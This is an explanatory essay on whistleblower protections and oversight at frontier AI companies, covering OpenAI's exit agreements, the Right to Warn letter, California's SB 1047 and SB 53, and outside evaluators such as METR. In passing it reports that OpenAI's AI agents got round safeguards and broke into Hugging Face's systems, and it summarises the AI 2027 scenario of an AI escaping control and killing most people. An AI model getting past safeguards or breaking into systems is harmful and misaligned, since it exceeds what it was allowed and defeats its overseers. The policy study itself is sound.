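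The concession had gaps. OpenAI kept non-disparagement terms where they were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of former staff. Some received emails releasing them from the clause, while others were told only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left open the possibility that it would change its mind. One person who was released from the non-disparagement clause noticed that the confidentiality clause still applied, and had to ask OpenAI for permission to say that it had released anyone. When Vox last updated its story, OpenAI had not ruled out excluding its critics from tender offers.

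### The letter of June 2024

Lawrence Lessig, who later represented the former employees in Musk's case, approached Kokotajlo after reading about the exit papers and represented his group for free. On 4 June 2024 the group published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its thirteen signatories were eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at one of the companies, and he still worked there when AIWI wrote up the case.

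The signatories argued that staff are among the few people able to hold AI companies to account, because governments know too little about what the companies are building. They wrote that whistleblower law did not help staff much because it protects people who report illegal activity, "whereas many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example of the gap in legal protection. Suppose a company finds in testing that users can trick its new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, it adds safeguards that its own staff consider flimsy, releases the model and misdescribes the test results. An employee quietly tells a government agency. It is doubtful whether the company has broken any law, so the employee may have no legal remedy if fired. When Bullock and Arnold wrote,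 California's general whistleblower statute, the most important protection for staff at these companies, covered only reports of lawbreaking. Later that year, the state passed a frontier AI law whose whistleblower protections went further.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
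2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

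The fourth principle asks for much more than the others, because it would let an employee publish company secrets. The signatories tried to soften it by accepting that staff should first go through an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. But they did not settle who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The federal bill they support would protect reports to government officials and within the company, but not disclosures to the media.

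The letter was weaker evidence than the exit papers because it named no model, test or incident. Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in remarks that Platformer quoted, that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of building the most capable and safest systems. Readers had no way to tell which account was right. The signatories could fairly say that the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about stopped them from being specific, but they were still asking the public to trust them.

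### What the companies adopted

AIWI lists no company that accepted the four principles as a package. Google did not answer reporters' questions about the letter. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened about two months before the letter came out.

The first principle made the most progress, but little of that was due to the letter. OpenAI had dropped its clause twelve days before it was published. Anthropic's standard severance agreements also contained non-disparagement terms. After these came to light in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since 1 June, three days before the letter. He added that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms and that people who had signed them could say so. Piper's reporting is the likelier cause of the changes at both companies.

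The third principle describes a culture, which outsiders cannot check by reading a policy. By November 2026, the position on the other three was roughly as follows.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | Dropped the standard clause in 2024 but kept mutual ones | Dropped the standard clause in 2024 | Lifted the ban after departure for new UK staff in 2026 |
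| Anonymous reporting | Runs a hotline and publishes its rules | Runs a hotline and publishes rules for breaches of its main safety policy | Reports having a channel but has not published a full policy |
| No retaliation for disclosure after other routes fail | Protects reports to authorities but treats media leaks as misconduct | Says it protects such disclosures | Says it protects such disclosures |

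The last row relies heavily on the companies' own answers to a questionnaire for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said they fully protected staff who went to outsiders when internal channels failed, and the Institute counted journalists as outsiders. OpenAI added that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies, which is a narrower promise. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) later listed "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, though an appendix acknowledges that European Union law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. So OpenAI has not adopted the fourth principle in any general way, and outsiders cannot check the other two companies' answers without seeing their full policies.

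OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is still the most detailed that any frontier company has published, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). An earlier version sent reports through the legal team, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised as a conflict of interest because that team's job is to defend the company. Under the 2026 version, a compliance team is in charge, and OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. Concerns about AI safety get a lighter process, which OpenAI does not regard as a formal investigation. Its stated purpose is to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information, so it offers little to a researcher who thinks they did and still chose badly. AIWI found no route for appealing directly to the board's safety committee.

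Researchers also have reason to be wary of internal channels. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. About 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, but people who had done so made up 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. These figures describe different groups, so they are only a rough guide to the risk. If the groups were the same, reporting internally first would go with roughly six times the risk of retaliation (95/75 against 5/25). The direction makes sense, since an employer can punish only people it has identified.

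Other companies have done less. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Meta and xAI zero out of ten on whether they state that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised Meta for enforcing such an agreement. AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response.

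In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. The SEC was a natural choice because its established whistleblower programme has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2012. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint. Five senators wrote to Altman that month asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised employees for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley followed in August with questions about possible SEC investigations, and in May 2025 he introduced the federal bill that Bullock and Arnold favour. The bill would stop employers from using contracts to waive its protections, but Congress has not passed it. Bullock and Arnold pointed out that OpenAI's promise left other AI companies free to offer contracts just as broad.

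### A lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

One of those companies was Google. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise the company for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left over military work, posted the clause online from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch had objected to the clause in a formal internal disclosure in September and nothing had changed.

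Liguori's interview prompted current staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, quotes one employee as saying of such disclosures that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms".

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires, so that the ban on criticism would end when they left. They still may not disparage Google while they work there, and existing contracts have not changed. Google did not say when it made the update, so the publicity may not have caused it. But the assurance to current staff came nine days after Liguori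 and Kirsch went public, whereas a month of internal complaints had produced nothing. As at OpenAI, the critics could point to named witnesses and the text of the clause, and they were asking for a change that would hardly burden Google.

Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids such a clause, like any other term in an agreement between a worker and an employer, to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show one of several specified failures, including crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health and safety. British law is therefore broader than the law the Right to Warn signatories complained about, since a danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule.

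The rest of the clause remains in force. Section 43J might protect someone who reveals that a model failed a safety test, but probably not someone who only calls Google's military contracts immoral, because that is an opinion. Many warnings about AI fall between these two cases because they concern harm that a future model might do, and a researcher cannot be sure that a court would accept a forecast as information tending to show a danger. Kirsch also complained that his clause made no exception for protected disclosures, although Google had told the Future of Life Institute a year earlier that its restrictions explicitly allowed internal reports and reports to regulators. Google may have been referring to other documents. Either way, a worker who reads only the contract would not learn that part of it is void.

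One employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban and concluded that "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Staff asked Google to amend the old contracts because an executive's assurance gives them little legal certainty. The clause lasts for life, and later managers could take a different view.

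## California's frontier AI bills and protection for whistleblowers

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so an employee thinking of reporting either company depends mostly on California law for protection. State Senator Scott Wiener tried twice to strengthen that law, each time as part of a larger bill to regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. The second, a milder bill called SB 53, became law exactly a year later.

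### Insiders on both sides of SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, submit to outside audits and be able to shut down any model they controlled. According to a later account by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers and asked a court to intervene before any harm happened. Together, the ban and the court orders would have come close to a legal power to delay a model.

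The bill also protected employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner that a model posed such a risk, even if their employer had broken no rule. According to the California Legislature's summary, the protection extended to people who worked for a developer's contractors and subcontractors.

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told legislators it would support the bill only if they amended it heavily. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe standards. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would decide what its safety plan contained. Before a disaster, the state could sue only if a developer had no plan, violated its plan, or lied about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk.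 After a disaster, a bad plan would count against the developer in court.

Anthropic also wanted a much narrower whistleblower clause. It proposed to protect only employees who reported that a company had broken its safety plan or lied about it, because it feared that broader wording would encourage leaks of trade secrets over matters that had little to do with catastrophe. The clause would not have protected an employee who reported that the plan itself was too weak. Anthropic also asked legislators to remove contractors from the clause, since the draft seemed to cover everyone "from data labelers to food vendors".

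Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's amendments, but not the ones about whistleblowers. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The company still called the whistleblower protections overly expansive and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright in a letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that the federal government had the expertise to deal with risks such as biological weapons, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He did not mention whistleblowers. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns.

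Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), answered the company a day later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was located. A developer could therefore escape the bill only by giving up its Californian customers, which makes OpenAI's warning about an exodus hard to believe. They added that OpenAI had already promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, to do most of what the bill required. The bill would have let the public check whether OpenAI kept these promises. As an example of why that mattered, they said that GPT-4 had been deployed in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures.

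OpenAI's preference for federal rules was more reasonable, because most expertise on weapons is in federal agencies. But it meant waiting for Congress, and Anthropic had predicted in its August letter that Congress would not act in time.

On 9 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier companies published a statement supporting it. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported a count of 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at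 Meta.

Those 37 people contradicted their employers during a lobbying campaign, which took some courage even though a few stayed anonymous. Only 15 OpenAI employees signed the statement, whereas more than 700 had threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal ten months earlier. The signatories made no threat, so Newsom risked little by disappointing them. The bill's opponents included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and the US Chamber of Commerce.

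Newsom vetoed SB 1047 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

That is an argument for regulating more models, yet SB 53 also covers only models that take enormous computing power to train, and most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenue. Newsom may have changed his mind, since the experts he appointed after the veto described such thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. Or he may have been more concerned about SB 1047's liability rules and the power it gave the state to enforce the law before any harm occurred, which SB 53 leaves out.

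### What survived into SB 53

In June 2025, the governor's experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They took no position on any bill, but they cited the Right to Warn letter and accepted its central point about the law, that a company can release a model without following its own safety policy and break no law, even though doing so is plainly risky. They suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report such risks in good faith. They were neutral on whether to cover contractors, which would make companies more accountable but require them to set up more reporting channels. The reviewers of their draft included at least two critics of OpenAI, Helen Toner and Lawrence Lessig.

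In a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Encode (2025), supporters of SB 53 tied the bill's whistleblower section directly to this recommendation. The Right to Warn signatories can claim some of the credit for the section, but not all of it, because SB 1047 had already contained a broader version.

Legislators scaled back the rest of SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists thirteen changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower section. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, early drafts of that section also covered officers and board members, and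 contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer must publish and follow one | Large developer must publish and follow one |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits, and court orders before harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
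| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone |
| Whistleblowers who report a danger | Employees of developers and their contractors | Developers' own risk staff |

Whistleblower protection probably survived because it costs companies so little. They have to pay for an audit even when nothing is wrong, but they can comply with a ban on retaliation by not punishing employees who report problems. Bullock and Arnold noted that even commentators who usually resist AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado and the policy writer Dean Ball, had reacted favourably to this part of SB 53.

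SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 letter more than it resembles SB 1047. Each company decides what its plan contains, and the state mainly penalizes companies for failing to disclose information, lying or not following their plans. Anthropic had also asked for the 15-day deadline, redacted public plans and the exclusion of contractors. These similarities don't prove that Anthropic's lobbying worked, since other companies also wanted a weaker law and the governor's experts had favoured transparency. Anthropic supported the bill even though it lost on two points. SB 53 does not make a company with a bad plan liable after a disaster, which had been the core of Anthropic's proposal, and the whistleblower section still covers dangers that break no rule.

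### How a report works under SB 53

To see how the statute works, suppose a biologist at a large AI company tests whether a new model would help an amateur make a deadly virus. She gets around the model's safeguards in an afternoon and finds that it then gives expert-level help. Her manager still plans to release it on Friday.

Her employer must be a "frontier developer". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines this as a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose the company also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, making it a "large" developer with extra duties.

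The act's special protection also depends on the employee's job, since it covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The biologist's work, testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, fits that description. A software engineer who saw the same results probably would not qualify.

She then needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

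- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The biologist's finding falls under the first heading, unless the same information is already public in much the same form. She doesn't have to prove that an attack will happen, and the law still protects her if her belief is reasonable but wrong.

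A member of the risk staff may take her concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague on that staff who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The act does not protect her if she goes to a journalist or a campaign group. It would therefore have left OpenAI's old exit agreements, which banned public criticism, largely untouched.

As a large developer, her employer must also let her report anonymously through an internal process. It must update her monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors, except any she has accused, at least once a quarter. If she reports a concern about a release planned for Friday, they might not see her report until almost three months after the release.

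If the company demotes a whistleblower, she can sue. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to the demotion. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have demoted her anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief during the case and must consider whether the demotion would frighten her colleagues into silence. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her legal fees. These provisions are useful because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a demotion. But the whistleblower chapter offers no reward and sets no fine for retaliation. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, welcomed the internal channel but criticised the gaps in the remedies and the narrow definition of who qualifies.

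The engineer at the next desk is protected instead by California's general whistleblower statute, which covers any employee who reports a breach of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 created new legal duties, which adds to the breaches employees can report. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety plan or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. If the plan requires safeguards that withstand a week of attacks, and the biologist got past them in an afternoon, the engineer can safely report that to the attorney general. If the plan promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a breach is much harder to show, which gives companies a reason to write vague plans.

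These rules don't cover some very worrying facts. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical model that users could trick into carrying out cyberattacks, which might do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple infrastructure. SB 53 would not clearly protect an employee who reported this danger, because the attacks would do far less than $1 billion in damage and might not injure more than 50 people. The company could also argue that an attack directed by a human user has human oversight. To be protected, the employee would have to find a breach of the safety plan or of some other law.

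A researcher who thinks the whole company is moving too fast is in an even weaker position. The researcher may be right that AI systems will soon do most AI research and that nobody knows how to control what follows, but that is not a specific danger in what the company is doing now. The law protects people who report a particular fault, while many insiders who want pacing object more generally to how fast AI is advancing.

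### Protection in New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Section 740 of the state's labor law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of casualties. An engineer in New York may therefore have better protection for reporting a danger than one in San Francisco.

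The European Union's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and this protection has applied since August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff. As Bommasani and colleagues noted, the Act also gives people a right to complain to the authority that supervises the market. But the directive centres on breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a danger that breaks no rule.

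The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in SB 53. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, again with no minimum amount of damage. It would also protect reports of security flaws that could let a foreign government steal a model. Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example would very likely qualify. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had sponsors in both parties and little opposition from industry. Congress still has not passed it, which supports Anthropic's prediction about federal delay. Congress could also weaken the states' rules by overriding them.

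### What thirty earlier whistleblowers did

A law that protects whistleblowers has little effect if nobody uses it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for lessons in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. They used news reports, interviews and academic work to record 58 facts about each case, including what moved the person to speak and what held them back.

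At least 26 of the 30 people (87%) appeared to have a moral motive, and at least ten also seemed to bear a grudge. Financial motives appeared in eight cases, although only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them. Only four sought anonymity. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% damaged their careers. The lower figure in each range assumes no such harm in the cases where the record was unclear, and the higher figure assumes harm in all of them.

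Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people who reported successfully and that it favours famous cases. It therefore cannot show how these people differ from colleagues who stayed silent or were ignored. Anonymous sources are also less likely to become famous, so the low figure for anonymity is nearly useless as an estimate for whistleblowers in general. Even if the sample were random, four cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 31%. The finding on moral motives is better supported, because a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could earn large rewards, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives.

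Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, perhaps more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. They cite experiments in which people generally reported more wrongdoing when they were paid for reporting it.

SB 53's fines are far too small for that to work. A whistleblower who received 30% of the maximum $1 million fine would get $300,000, less than 1% of the average Anthropic employee's estimated wealth of $44 million at the company's listing. The fine would have to be about $147 million for a 30% share to match that wealth. Few employees would lose all their wealth by reporting, because they would keep their vested shares, but a reward this small would still not change anyone's decision.

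The 30 cases also suggest that people often lose faith in internal channels. Fifteen of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation, but at least 25 made their last report to an outsider, so at least ten of those 15 eventually went outside. Doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged at least 12 of the 30, and perhaps as many as 25.

Andreas Kirsch's fruitless internal complaint at Google DeepMind suggests that staff at AI companies have some grounds for the same doubt. His complaint was about a contract, though, and a company might respond faster to evidence of a dangerous model. SB 53 should at least make the channels better known among risk staff, because employers must display a notice of these employees' rights or send them one every year. Engineers who don't count as risk staff have no right to that notice.

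Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the law works. Employee reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law because they may contain information that could threaten public safety. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year, but these will not show whether a report changed a company's plans. A low total could mean that companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid to report.

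### Whether disclosure can slow development

If the biologist in the example reports her finding to the attorney general, SB 53 gives that office no power to stop Friday's release. The act allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation if the company has broken its safety plan, misled the public or failed to file a required document. Anthropic took in an average of $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A court could fine a company for several violations at once, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fines, but no large developer would delay a valuable model to save $1 million.

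The safety plan is a more promising source of delay. If a company promises in its plan not to release a model until it has passed certain tests, SB 53 makes that promise legally binding. But the company can rewrite the plan to weaken the commitment, and then has up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Recursive self-improvement would happen through this internal use, perhaps long before the public saw the resulting model. The office cannot halt the work, but the state may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. For now, these reports can at most speed up a political decision to slow AI.

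A whistleblower's report is most likely to delay a model if it reaches someone inside the company who already has the power to stop it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors complained that management had not kept them informed. SB 53 requires large developers to give their directors employees' warnings at least once a quarter, even if the chief executive objects. At OpenAI, a warning could also reach the nonprofit's safety committee, which could block the release if it heard in time and was willing to act.

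Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement like the one SB 53 lost. A law signed there in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal a problem that no employee has noticed or dared to report, but like an employee's report, it only provides information.

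The politicians behind these state laws seem to have concluded that information was not enough. On 3 September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to agree to pace development until safety research caught up, with independent verification. *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, linked the call to reports that OpenAI's AI agents had got round safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their letter, released by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all". The slowdown they proposed would be voluntary, and SB 53 gives California no power to order one.

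## Organisations founded by people who left AI companies

An agreement to pace AI development, like the one Wiener and his colleagues proposed, would need detailed rules and someone to check that companies followed them. Former employees have started organisations to do both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract, runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and drafts rules for slowing AI down. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, founded Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests models and checks companies' claims about safety. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI, but they started a competitor, hoping to change the industry by building frontier AI more carefully.

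### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. An insider tells the press that the newest system is out of control, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee continues at full speed, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other the committee slows development and keeps control of the AI.

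In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, which is the usual objection to slowing down.

In November 2026 METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* put the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. This supports the scenario's account of how fast AI would improve and so gives the forecast more authority, but it doesn't test whether the AI would turn on people.

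The group moved from forecasts to policy proposals with *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but can delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Under the plan, countries coordinate before the United States regulates seriously at home. A week after the July letter from AI companies' employees, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that it might be better to start at home. It argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal the designs. That partly answers Vance, although China could still do its own research.

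They offered four options, which they had put together in about a week and called tentative:

1. Ban companies from improving frontier models for a time.
2. Make companies use most of their computing power to serve customers and do published safety research.
3. Let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, and have independent assessors judge whether each company is below it.

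Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option the best if a government can carry it out well, but they admit that risk assessment is subjective. Their example of a limit is a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. A company that used its whole allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% a year, which few voters would knowingly accept. Assessors would probably also struggle to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

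The second option is easier to check. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a company should devote at least 70% of its computing power to external inference, which means running finished models for customers, and at least 25% to safety research. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses half of them to develop better models. It would have to use at least 700,000 to serve customers and 250,000 for safety research, leaving at most 50,000 for everything else. Its computing power for developing better models would fall by at least 90%. The company could still sell its existing models, so the rule would cost it less than a full pause, which matters for a company with expenses as high as Anthropic's.

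Auditors working inside the company would check how it used its chips and whether it had published all the code and results from the safety chips, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety, which researchers often dispute. A company that secretly wanted to build a more capable model on those chips would have to share the work with its competitors. This would remove most of the incentive to cheat, but a published discovery would speed up everyone, including China.

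The percentages would also need regular adjustment. If the company doubled its stock of chips every year, its 5% allowance would grow back to the original 500,000 chips in just over three years, and better algorithms would shorten that time. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure what frontier models can do and adjust the minimums to match. The rules would also have to stop two laboratories from buying access to each other's models for AI research and counting it as customer use.

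No government had adopted any of the four options by early December 2026. Wiener, Bores and Didech called for pacing a month after Lifland and colleagues published, but the timing alone does not show that the publication led to their call. The AI Futures Project has also begun to judge companies' attempts at restraint, and has estimated how much time Anthropic's postponement of its next training run would gain.

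### What METR could see and what it changed

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she wanted a neutral organisation to develop tests for dangerous abilities. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside the company. Her project began within the Alignment Research Center, which was led by another former OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano. It became independent in December 2023.

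METR first influenced the industry through what it called responsible scaling policies, which it described in September 2023. Under such a policy, a company promises in advance to strengthen its safeguards if tests show its models becoming more dangerous. Anthropic published one that month, the first of its kind according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Its leading competitors followed, and METR's *Updates* from February 2025 lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. Later that year, SB 53 made such plans, which former insiders had promoted, compulsory for large developers.

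METR needed access to find out whether companies kept such promises, but for years it had no formal arrangement. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a METR statement that companies had given it some non-public access and free computing, but without lasting commitments. Access improved in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

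After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they had planned two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. The companies then bargained over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied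 wanting to approve the full text of reports.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October gave METR much more freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware and office space. Anthropic created two lower tiers for other evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

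METR's terms have varied considerably from one project to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts, during six days at OpenAI | Non-public information |
| October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Any part of the review, or all of it by a veto; Anthropic removed nothing |
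| November study of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data over about 11 weeks, and staff interviews | Non-public information, though METR could disclose that something was missing |
| Embedded work at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrowly defined information; METR may publicly question a removal |
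| Embedded work at OpenAI | Internal material chosen for each assessment | Confidential information |

OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, is not allowed to publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believed they had lost their jobs over their communication with evaluators, so staff may hesitate to talk at all.

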